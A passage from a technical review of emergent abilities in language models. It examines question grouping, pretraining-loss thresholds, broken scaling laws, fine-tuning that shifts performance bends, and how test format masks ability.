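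A medium-sized model might have strong preferences but little knowledge. It would then score far above chance on the questions where its preferences happen to be right, and far below on the others. A larger model with weaker preferences would be closer to chance on both. This would produce opposite curves for the two groups without distractions or double descent. Wu and Lo's examples look much like this. On a question about what people make from cacao seeds, Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters gave "chocolate" probabilities of 0.37, 0.71 and 0.32. On the question about the 35 problems, they gave the right answer probabilities of 0.17, 0.04 and 0.08. In both cases the 1-billion-parameter model spread its probability more evenly than the 160-million-parameter one.

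Wu and Lo applied the same grouping to three tasks without emergent abilities, including ARC and HellaSwag, and did not find opposing curves. That counts against the idea that grouping always creates the pattern. But models improve steadily on those tasks, so they are not just guessing, and chance has less effect on how the questions are grouped. A better test would be to rank the questions using one set of small models and plot the scores of a different set.

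The U-shape for hard questions mostly disappears when accuracy is the metric. Accuracy on the hardest groups drops to near zero, well below chance, and stays there. Wu and Lo argue that this happens because accuracy doesn't reflect a model's gradual loss of confidence in a wrong option. This applies the metric-artifact argument to a group of questions instead of a whole benchmark.

### Forecasting the rise from the two groups

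Wu and Lo turned the pattern into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. Using only models below the threshold, they fitted a parabola to scores on the hardest third of the questions and a fifth-degree polynomial to scores on the easiest third. They extended both curves to larger models and averaged them, then converted the average into accuracy with a straight line fitted to the same small models.

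On MMLU, the method predicted the rise, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to the same models' overall accuracy did not. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve did reasonably well but missed the acceleration. This test is harder than most forecasting tests because none of the models used for fitting had reached the steep part of the rise.

However, the method needs a threshold, and Wu and Lo found theirs by looking at the full accuracy curve, including the large models. Someone with only the small models wouldn't know the rise was about to begin. The forecast held up under most other thresholds, but the fifth-degree version failed at one lower threshold on MMLU. The choice of polynomial matters more. Seventh-degree curves for the easy questions and fourth- or sixth-degree curves for the hard ones forecast badly. A parabola that has passed its lowest point keeps getting steeper, so the method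 will predict a steep climb for the hard questions whether or not one is coming.

### Multiple-choice forecasts since 2025

A more common method first predicts the negative log-likelihood of the right answer from compute, then converts it into accuracy. According to Krajewski and colleagues, Meta's developers used this method for Llama 3. The second step should fail if wrong options make the link between likelihood and accuracy very loose. On the benchmarks Krajewski and colleagues tested, however, average log-probability, loss and Brier score each predicted average accuracy closely, with an *R*² above 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit). So within a family of models trained to one recipe, much of the disorder that wrong options cause on single questions seems to average out.

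The two-stage forecasts were still worse. For models with more compute than those used in the fit, they were off by an average of 4.4 to 4.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the researchers' own law, which predicts accuracy directly from compute. In the main test of the direct law, errors on six multiple-choice benchmarks ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 3.0 on HellaSwag. MMLU was not among the six. The law also becomes reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by task.

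Results also depend on details of the test. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 showed smooth, predictable improvement as pretraining loss fell. It also compared two studies that shared some tasks and training texts. MMLU scores rose in both, but the curves differed greatly in shape and noise. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance went up and down in one study, which offered fewer answer options, and improved cleanly in the other. The number of options should matter if wrong options shape the curve, but the two studies also differed in other ways, such as model architecture.

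Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, also group questions by difficulty, but differently from Wu and Lo. They had each of eight small models try every question 100 times, then grouped questions whose success rates grew in a similar way. They set aside the groups with no clear trend, extrapolated the others, and used those to estimate the score on the full test. For a 70-billion-parameter model with about 27 times the compute of the largest of the eight, the average error over eight benchmarks was 1.55 points. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the error was 1.4 points, compared with 5.6 for a forecast that predicted the loss first and then the score from it. Xu and colleagues used results from a large model, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2, to adjust the final step of their method. Without those results, the average error was 2.65 points.

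Xu and colleagues left out tests that compare the model's scores for the listed options. Their law assumes that the loss on the right answer matches the model's success rate, and they explain that this assumption fails on such tests. Their good result on MMLU-Pro therefore applies to answers that the model writes out, and doesn't show that choices between listed options are equally predictable.

Two methods from 2026 base their forecasts on more information about small models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that average loss is not enough to predict every task, and trains a network to predict accuracy from the losses on individual tokens and the model's earlier scores. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) makes the questions easier by showing the model part of a worked solution or by letting a stronger model influence its choice of words. Small models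 that normally score near zero then get some answers right, and their accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, the researchers predicted the school mathematics score of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 points of the true 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low. The models in these tests wrote out their answers, so it is not yet known whether hints would work as well on multiple-choice questions when a small model stays at chance because it keeps preferring a wrong option.

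## Thresholds in pretraining loss

Developers can spend the same training compute on more parameters or on more data, and the resulting models will differ in loss. Du and colleagues therefore measured scale by pretraining loss. They argue that a model's abilities depend on its loss, whatever mix of parameters and data produced it, and that performance on some tasks stays at chance until the loss falls below a certain value.

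### Equal loss and equal scores

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. All of them shared an architecture and vocabulary and were trained on the same corpus, which was four-fifths English and one-fifth Chinese. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The researchers tested a checkpoint of these models about every 43 billion tokens. The other 28 models had at most 6 billion parameters and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens.

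The 12 test datasets covered six kinds of task, each in English and Chinese: factual questions, everyday plausibility, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exams, and math word problems. On all of them, models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same. On TriviaQA, a factual question dataset, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996, so scores almost always rose as loss fell. When the researchers plotted scores against compute instead, the three main models followed separate curves on most tasks.

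Two other model families, LLaMA and Pythia, mostly fit the pattern. The exception was the largest LLaMA model, which did worse early in training than smaller ones at the same loss. Du and colleagues read the LLaMA values off published plots, and they suspect that smoothing in those plots caused the discrepancy.

Two models could reach the same average loss with different strengths, so equal loss does not guarantee equal scores. The equal scores therefore suggest that models trained on the same text learn things in roughly the same order, and that larger models need fewer tokens to reach the same level.

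### Four tasks with a threshold

On eight of the 12 datasets, scores improved from the start. On MMLU, C-Eval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K, all three main models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues think these tasks are harder. RACE, a reading comprehension exam, uses a similar prompt to MMLU, with multiple-choice questions after a few solved examples. But its questions are about an article included in the prompt, and RACE scores rose from the start. The prompt format alone therefore probably doesn't explain the flat stretch on MMLU, though fine-tuning can move such thresholds.

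The evidence for the threshold is weaker than the number of models suggests. The 28 smaller models never scored above chance on these four tasks, so the agreement between sizes rests on three training runs. The tasks also form two closely related pairs. LLaMA and Pythia add no evidence here, because the largest Pythia model doesn't beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers published no training curves for either benchmark. However, Du and colleagues found similar bends on three BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent.

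*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) provides some independent support from small networks trained on an artificial recall task. Larger networks needed fewer training examples to acquire each ability, but networks of different sizes acquired it at nearly the same loss. In one comparison, however, the smallest network acquired an ability at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest, a noticeable gap given that other transitions in these experiments came at losses of about 0.065 and 0.1.

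In their survey, Berti and colleagues describe the improvement below a loss of 2.2 as abrupt, but Du and colleagues themselves write that performance "gradually climbs" as the loss decreases further. The curve is flat and then slopes upwards, which supports a threshold more than a sudden jump.

### Re-scoring with continuous metrics

Du and colleagues tested the metric-artifact hypothesis by re-scoring the checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. The probability stayed near chance and began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score's curve also bent there, but the score had already been improving before the threshold, as the metric-artifact hypothesis would predict, so the interpretation of the Brier result is disputed.

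The argument turns on what a model can achieve without knowing anything. Suppose that a model gives the options A to D the same probabilities whatever the question is, and that each letter is right a quarter of the time, as in MMLU. Its average Brier score is then

$$\text{Brier} = 0.5 + \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k^2$$

If the model always puts all its probability on A, its Brier score is 1.5. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 it scores 0.80, and with 0.25 on each letter it scores 0.75, the best possible for a model that ignores the question. It can therefore halve its score by losing its preference for one letter. For this reason, Du and colleagues treat 0.75 as the level of chance and don't count improvement as progress on the task until the score falls below it. In their models, this happened only after the loss had passed the threshold.

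A Brier score above 0.75 does not prove that a model has learned nothing about the task. A model that assigns 0.7 to its top option and 0.1 to each of the other three, and whose top option is right 30% of the time, has a Brier score of 0.96 even though it beats the 25% accuracy expected by chance. Its average probability for the right answer is 0.28, also slightly above chance. The flat curve for that probability is therefore better evidence of a threshold than the Brier score, although opposite trends on easy and hard questions could still cancel out in it.

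In an appendix, Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to earlier findings against emergence. Xia and colleagues had found that the perplexity of the correct options improves smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues reply that the perplexity of the wrong options can fall at the same time, and that in Xia and colleagues' results the two diverge only at the end of training.

They also reinterpret the smooth LaMDA curves in the mirage paper. One of the paper's Brier scores seems too low for a small model, so they suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options. By their count, the comparison covers four tasks, with two, two, four and five options. Uniform guessing would then score 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16, and only the largest LaMDA model beats these values. If they are right about the division, the smaller models were mostly becoming less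 confident in wrong answers, and the smooth curves don't show that those models were learning the tasks.

The re-scoring covers only the two exams. Du and colleagues scored GSM8K and its translation by exact match alone, and exact match would produce a flat start on long answers even if the model improved steadily.

### From a loss to a model size

Du and colleagues propose a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. With performance rescaled so that guessing counts as 0, they write

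$$\text{performance}(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *η* is the threshold and *f* is any function that rises as the loss *L* falls. The definition leaves open whether *f* starts at zero, which would give a bend, or at some higher value, which would give a jump.

To convert the threshold into a model size, they use a scaling law for a fixed amount of training data:

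$$L(N) = L_{\infty} + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here *L*∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and *N*₀ is the size at which the loss is 1 above it. Setting *L*(*N*) equal to *η* and solving for *N* gives the critical size:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = N_0\,(\eta - L_{\infty})^{-1/\alpha}$$

Suppose *L*∞ is 1.7, *η* is 2.2 and *α* is 0.3. Then *η* − *L*∞ is 0.5, which raised to the power −1/0.3 is about 10, so the ability appears at about 10*N*₀. The table also uses an invented *f* for a test with four options, which rises in a straight line from chance at a loss of 2.2 to a perfect score at 1.7.

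| Model size, in multiples of *N*₀ | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 2.70 | 2.42 | 2.20 | 2.06 | 1.95 | 1.88 |
| Accuracy | 25% | 25% | 25% | 46% | 62% | 73% |

Accuracy never jumps here, though it would seem to if someone tested only the models at 3*N*₀ and 100*N*₀. The critical size is also very sensitive to the threshold. Lowering *η* from 2.2 to 2.1 would double the critical size to about 21*N*₀.

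The account makes emergence partly predictable. If size doesn't matter at a given loss, a developer can train a small model for a long time, see at what loss an ability appears, and calculate which larger models will reach that loss. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens took roughly one-eighteenth of the compute of the 32-billion-parameter run. The method works only for thresholds that the small model can reach. Du and colleagues warn that performance at higher losses doesn't predict performance below a threshold, and that larger models may not have any new thresholds.

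### Broken scaling laws

A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula for curves that consist of several such lines joined by bends, which they call breaks. With one break it is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

where *x* is a measure of scale and *y* is, for example, the error rate. The constant *a* is the limit that *y* approaches, *b* sets the height of the curve, *c*₀ is its slope before the break, *c*₁ is the change in slope, *d* is the position of the break, and *f* is its width, so that a small *f* means a sharp bend.

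If *c*₀ is zero, the error stays at the level of guessing until *x* gets close to *d*. Suppose guessing gives 75% errors, *a* is 0, *c*₁ is 0.3 and the break is very sharp. The error rate is then 75% up to *d*, 61% at 2*d* and 38% at 10*d*. Du and colleagues found the same kind of curve, with a flat part, a bend and a gradual improvement.

A formula with enough breaks can fit any smooth curve, so the broken law should be tested on its forecasts. On a set of language tasks, it gave the best forecast 75% of the time, compared with 10% for the best of four simpler formulas. Krajewski and colleagues later found that it had no such advantage over their own simple law, so the result depends partly on the tasks and on the competing formulas.

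Caballero and colleagues also studied how early a forecast can be made. They trained a small network on four-digit addition with between 144 and 1,008 examples, and averaged more than 1,000 training runs for each number of examples. The break came at about 415 examples, but their forecasts worked only when they had results from networks trained on at least 720. When they simulated the curve without noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs, they still needed results from at least 415 examples, so more precise results from well below this sharp break were not enough to forecast what came after it.

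Caballero and colleagues plotted a network's loss on new addition problems against training steps. The curve had two breaks, so a curve can bend without a harsh metric. But the network was tiny and learned only addition, so its loss on addition was its whole loss. The experiment doesn't show that a language model's many skills have breaks of the same kind. They also call any curve with at least one break emergent, which covers nearly every curve in their paper, including gentle ones.

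### Smooth laws that look like thresholds

A flat stretch doesn't prove that an ability is absent. The law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores has no threshold, and predicts some ability at every level of compute. In this invented example, −ln *Q* halves with each tenfold increase in compute, where *Q* is accuracy rescaled so that guessing counts as 0:

| Relative compute | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
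|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln *Q* | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy with four options | 25.0% | 25.5% | 31% | 46% | 65% |

Anyone looking at the accuracies would place a threshold between the second and third models. The second model's half-point gain would be hard to distinguish from noise, even on a test as long as MMLU.

The two accounts differ most near chance performance, where neither group's analysis separates them. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs within 5 points of chance, and Du and colleagues did not compare their bend with a smooth curve, so it is unclear whether the ability is absent at losses above 2.2 or too weak to measure. In either case, a developer with only small models would have trouble predicting the rise.

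### When equal loss goes with unequal ability

The value of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' corpus and vocabulary. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, with a total negative log-likelihood of 550. If one model's vocabulary splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's splits it into 200, their losses per token are 2.2 and 2.75. Du and colleagues suggest measuring all models on one public text and correcting for vocabulary.

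The text used to measure loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, which tests how well a model picks the continuation of a described situation, both sets of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text. When loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed to score much higher than the RedPajama models at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, changing the text reversed which training collection looked better.

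Training data strongly affect what a given loss indicates about a model. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that changing the pretraining data substantially shifted the relationship between models' loss on one text and their loss on others, while changing the vocabulary had a minor effect and changing the architecture had very little. In an extreme case, Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, and the models improved on general questions but stayed at chance on code and mathematics. A falling average loss can produce an ability only if the corpus contains something relevant to it.

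*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) found that architecture matters more. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. The researchers trained such models on 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 used per token. Adding experts always lowered the pretraining loss, and scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag improved as the loss fell. Performance on GSM8K improved up to a point, then sometimes got worse as the loss kept falling. At the same pretraining loss, models that used more experts per token were better at mathematics.

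The choice of metric can't explain this, because the loss on the correct GSM8K answers got worse along with accuracy. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, did not remove the pattern. Changes in learning rate and starting weights had similar effects. Du and colleagues had limited their claim to a fixed architecture and identified models of this kind as an open question, so the result restricts their account without contradicting their data. The restriction matters because many leading models now use mixtures of experts.

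### Forecasts from loss and from compute

Even within one study, pretraining loss often predicts performance on individual tasks poorly. Lourie and colleagues could not classify 28 tasks as predictable. As the loss fell, performance got worse on some of these tasks and rose and fell on others. On the rest, it was noisy, showed no trend or improved suddenly. A task can also show no trend because the range of models tested is too narrow. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study but a clearer one in another study with a wider range of losses.

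Averaging loss over tokens hides some of the information needed to predict task accuracy. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trained a network on the losses of individual tokens, and across 66 tasks it predicted accuracy 44% better than S-shaped curves based on average loss. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) uses compute to predict the loss on the correct answers to each of 17 tasks, without using the general loss. It then converts each predicted loss into accuracy and combines the results into a forecast for a larger benchmark. For a held-out model, the forecast was 0.384 and the actual score was 0.387. The forecast averages over many tasks, so errors on single tasks can cancel.

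*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the score developers can expect to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute once they have trained the model further. This attainable score follows a smooth, S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute. Individual model families may still improve unevenly, because they can fall short of the attainable score by varying amounts.

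Later training also weakens the link between pretraining loss and ability. This problem became prominent in November 2026, when Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress for AI developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code, and that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once this loss reached about 0.76. This resembles a threshold, but other parts of training also changed between those models, so the lower loss may not explain the new ability.

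Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who had also led the 2020 work on scaling laws, responded in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. As an example, the Rupture Brief cites Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1, which have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

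Open-weight models show a similar trend. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among reasoning models with equal pretraining perplexity, scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 52% as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The estimate hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or other pretraining data. Du and colleagues tested models straight after pretraining, so these gains don't conflict with their threshold, but the gains limit the threshold's use for predicting what a finished model can do.

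## Too little training on the task, its format or its prompts

A model may fail a test because it has had too little practice at that kind of test. Small and large models often train on the same text, but a small one may need more of it to learn to answer multiple-choice questions by letter, write out a worked solution or use solved examples in a prompt. On this account, a benchmark score starts to rise at the scale where pretraining alone provides enough practice. Researchers can test this by giving weaker models the missing practice and checking whether scores start to rise at a smaller scale.

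### Fine-tuning moves the bend

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, ran this test on OpenLLaMA, open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used checkpoints from throughout training and four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognise grammatical sentences. With solved examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored at or near chance on all four, while the two larger models rose above chance by the end of training. The researchers then fine-tuned the checkpoints on each task. MMLU has no proper training set, so they trained on its test questions and measured performance on its separate validation questions.

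Like Du and colleagues, they plotted scores against pretraining loss *L*, and they described the curve with a hinge:

$$\text{performance}(L) = A\,\max(E - L,\,0) + B$$

*B* is the score on the flat part, *E* is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and *A* is how fast the score rises as the loss falls further. If *B* is 25%, *E* is 1.8 and *A* is 60 points per unit of loss, a model with a loss of 1.9 scores 25% and one with a loss of 1.7 scores 31%.

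After fine-tuning, the curves kept this shape, but the bend came at a higher loss, so weaker models were already past it. More fine-tuning data moved the bend to a still higher loss. Models of different sizes with equal loss showed the same shift.

Fine-tuning also slightly raised the flat part of the curve, probably because the models learned which answers are common. On GSM8K, always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%, so a small gain above zero after fine-tuning is not evidence of mathematical skill.

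Further experiments on MMLU help narrow down what the weaker models lacked. Removing all five solved examples from the prompt did not move the bend. Prefix tuning, which trains a few artificial tokens at the start of the prompt and leaves the model's own parameters alone, did not move it either, although it did improve models that were already past the bend. But LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to very simple changes in the weights, moved the bend about as far as full fine-tuning did, even in its most restricted form. So moving the bend seems to require changing the model's parameters, but a very simple change is enough.

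Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning speeds up a real change inside the model or brings out an ability that was already there. The LoRA result slightly favours the second explanation, since such a restricted update can store few facts about 57 school and university subjects. The update could still build a small missing mechanism, such as one that connects an answer to its letter. Prefix tuning failed, which suggests that if the ability is already there, a better prompt does not easily bring it out.

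These results compete with the metric-artifact hypothesis on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Snell and colleagues re-scored both with a continuous metric based on the probability of the correct answer, and the bend remained. For GSM8K, both explanations can hold. Fine-tuning may make each step of a solution more reliable, and exact match may then make that improvement look sudden.

### Forecasting a rise from flat scores

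Snell and colleagues used the moving bend to make forecasts. If *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, the loss at the bend follows what they call an emergence law:

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

The constants *k*, *α* and *C* differ from task to task. To forecast the bend for an ordinary prompt, the researchers set *D* to the number of solved examples in it. Here is an invented case with *k* = 0.005, *α* = 2, *C* = 1.8 and natural logarithms:

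| Fine-tuning examples, *D* | 5 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the bend, *E*(*D*) | 1.81 | 1.91 | 2.04 | 2.22 |

Suppose the best available model has a loss of 2.0. Its training run will show a bend after fine-tuning on 1,000 or 10,000 examples but not on 100. A forecaster could fit the law to the bends visible at large values of *D*, extend it to *D* = 5, and predict that models start to succeed with a five-example prompt at a loss of 1.81.

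This treats five examples in a prompt as if the model had trained on them, which is only a convenient assumption. Setting *D* to 1 or doubling it made little difference to the forecasts. For the actual test, the researchers fitted the law to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and used the larger models to check the result:

| Benchmark | Predicted loss at the bend | Actual loss at the bend | Lead in training compute |
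|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |

The last column shows how far ahead the researchers could make a forecast. They left out the latest checkpoints one by one, found the weakest set that still gave a successful forecast, and compared its compute with that of the first model past the bend.

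They counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss. That is generous, because a gap of 0.1 can mean a large difference in model size. In the loss figures that Snell and colleagues use for Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, it separates the 13-billion-parameter model from the 34-billion one. The forecasts in the table are closer than that, but they depend heavily on the data. Leaving out the two smallest fine-tuning sets for CoLA raised the error from 0.06 to 0.63. On CommonsenseQA, using one random sample of the training data at each size instead of two raised the error from 0.003 to 1.56 in one case and to 0.035 in the other.

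Still, these forecasts of when a rise will begin are based almost entirely on models that show no rise. Most scaling laws for benchmarks, including that of Krajewski and colleagues, start from models that already beat chance. Van Adrichem and colleagues later gave hints to small models and forecast much further ahead on school mathematics, across a factor of 1,000 in compute.

Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, a set of programming problems called APPS. Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters solved 0.04% of them, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. They used fine-tuned versions of these models to predict that success would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Checking this prediction would require a larger model trained on the same data.

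### Equal practice for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) came to the question through a dispute about model rankings in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They tested 56 base models, which had not been further trained as chatbots and had 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal training compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

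From late 2023, developers' technical reports began to mention pretraining data that resembles benchmark tasks, such as instructions with answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task, which differs from leaking the test questions. They consider it legitimate or at least unavoidable, but it makes models hard to compare. To correct for this, they train every model further on the same task data before testing it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.

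After this training, the gap between older and newer models shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers also produced the gap deliberately by fine-tuning some of the older models, which then beat the untouched ones by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Further fine-tuning of both groups removed the difference again.

They then took the older models and measured, at several stages of fine-tuning, how much pretraining compute a model needs before its score begins to rise:

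| MMLU: practice questions | 0 | 6,400 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute at the bend (operations) | 1.3 × 10²² | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

| GSM8K: practice problems | 0 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute at the bend (operations) | 2.2 × 10²² | 9.1 × 10²¹ | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

The bend moved to models with 23 times less compute on MMLU and 17 times less on GSM8K. A straight line also fitted accuracy against the logarithm of compute better, with *R*² rising from 0.63 to 0.95 on MMLU and from 0.52 to 0.86 on GSM8K.

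An abstract of the paper on the researchers' institute page says that emergent behaviour largely vanished after the adjustment, while the published version says that it disappears gradually. The more cautious published wording fits the results better, because even after 64,000 practice questions the fitted MMLU curve is flat below the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. But someone who tested only fine-tuned models with more than a billion parameters would see a nearly straight line and no jump.

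The MMLU bend moved even though the researchers used accuracy as the metric throughout. The sharp rise also remained when they left the models unchanged and switched to the Brier score. This is strong evidence against a pure metric explanation for MMLU in its usual form. They report no comparable re-scoring of GSM8K, where the scoring rule may still contribute.

The multiple-choice practice questions came from other tests, so they probably taught the format more than the content. But practice on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems could well teach mathematics, so an earlier rise on GSM8K doesn't show that the weaker models could already solve the problems and lacked only familiarity with the test.

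The remedy also worked less well on some harder benchmarks. The gap between older and newer models shrank by only 33% on MMLU-Pro and 19% on the hardest level of MATH, a competition mathematics test. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the gap shrank by about two-thirds, from 4.9 to 1.6 points. This suggests that practice has to match the test closely.

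### The same questions in another format

Multiple-choice tests come in two formats that require very different things of a model. In the MMLU format, the prompt lists the options and the model has to answer with a letter. In a cloze test, the prompt contains only the question, and the researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the text of each answer. For a question about the capital of France, the model has to connect "Paris" with a letter such as C in the MMLU format, but only has to give "Paris" a higher probability than "Lyon" in a cloze test.

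ARC and HellaSwag normally use the cloze format, and scores on them rise without a jump. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote both in the MMLU format, models stayed near chance up to about 10²² to 10²³ operations and then improved sharply. The sharp rise remained when they used the Brier score. Putting MMLU in the cloze format made accuracy rise more smoothly, and newer models no longer did better than older ones at equal compute.

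This is the best evidence that format matters, because the questions and the measure of success stayed the same. It also suggests that the jump on MMLU largely reflects when models learn to answer by letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that smaller models are especially biased toward the letter A.

But format can't be the only cause of flat scores, because Du and colleagues' models improved from the start on RACE, which has similar prompts but supplies the facts in an article. Perhaps a weak model can handle the format or recall the facts but can't do both at once, though nobody seems to have tested this.

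### Easier tests of the same ability

Developmental psychologists know from work with children that a test can hide an ability by demanding other skills as well. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, examined whether such extra demands hold back weaker models more than stronger ones. They tested 13 open models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters and no fine-tuning.

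They used an easier and a harder test for each of four abilities. For two kinds of reasoning problem, the easier test was to give the right answer more probability than the alternatives, and the harder one was to write out the answer. For grammar, the easier test compared the probabilities of two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The harder one presented both sentences and asked which was more grammatical. For word prediction, the easier test measured the probability of a passage's last word, and the harder one measured it after asking the model what word was likely to come next.

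For the three abilities scored by accuracy, they measured the gap as the log-odds on the easy test minus the log-odds on the hard one. A model that gets 60% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one has a gap of 1.8, while one that gets 90% and 80% has a gap of 0.8.

The gap tended to shrink as models grew, and the trend was statistically significant for three of the four abilities. The exception was a set of trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as what a coat costs if it and a chair cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. The gap generally did not shrink in the Pythia family, perhaps because those models had much less training data than the others. Hu and Frank also followed one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo, through ten training checkpoints. On both abilities they tracked, performance became good earlier on the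 easier test.

Guessing may explain part of the gap on the reasoning problems. A model that guesses at random will pick the right one of two answers half the time but almost never write it out, so it shows a large gap without any hidden ability. The grammar tests avoid this problem because guessing scores 50% on both. The gap shrank there too, but the evidence is weaker (*p* = 0.046), and the Pythia and OLMo models stayed close to chance on the harder test at every size.

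Hu and Frank see their results as complementing those of the mirage paper, which seems right. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, instead of reading its written answer, is partly a change of metric. But asking the model about grammar gives it a different task, and re-scoring its answers would not reveal the preference that the sentence probabilities show.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* calls the underlying mistake "auxiliary oversight" (2024), meaning the assumption that a model that fails a test of some competence must lack that competence. The opposite assumption, that the competence is always there underneath, would be just as wrong. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed individual facts through pretraining and tested each in several formats. Success came at very different times:

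| Format | Training step at which the format emerged |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence, filling in a blank | 70,000 |
| Open question | 85,000 |
| Multiple choice | 99,000 |
| Multiple choice with a negation | 868,000 |
| Verification | third stage of pretraining |

Models often know a fact in one format and not in another, even when they can handle both. If the format only hid what a model knew, a fact it could retrieve in one format should become available in the others as soon as it could handle them. This happened for 72% of the facts tested with multiple choice, but only 50% with open questions and 32% with sentence completion. Some failures that look like trouble with the format are therefore gaps in knowledge.

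In this study, models could answer open questions before they could answer multiple-choice ones, whereas Hu and Frank treat choosing an answer as easier than writing one. This difference probably arises because Hu and Frank's choices worked like a cloze test, in which the model never has to read the options.

### Solved examples in the prompt

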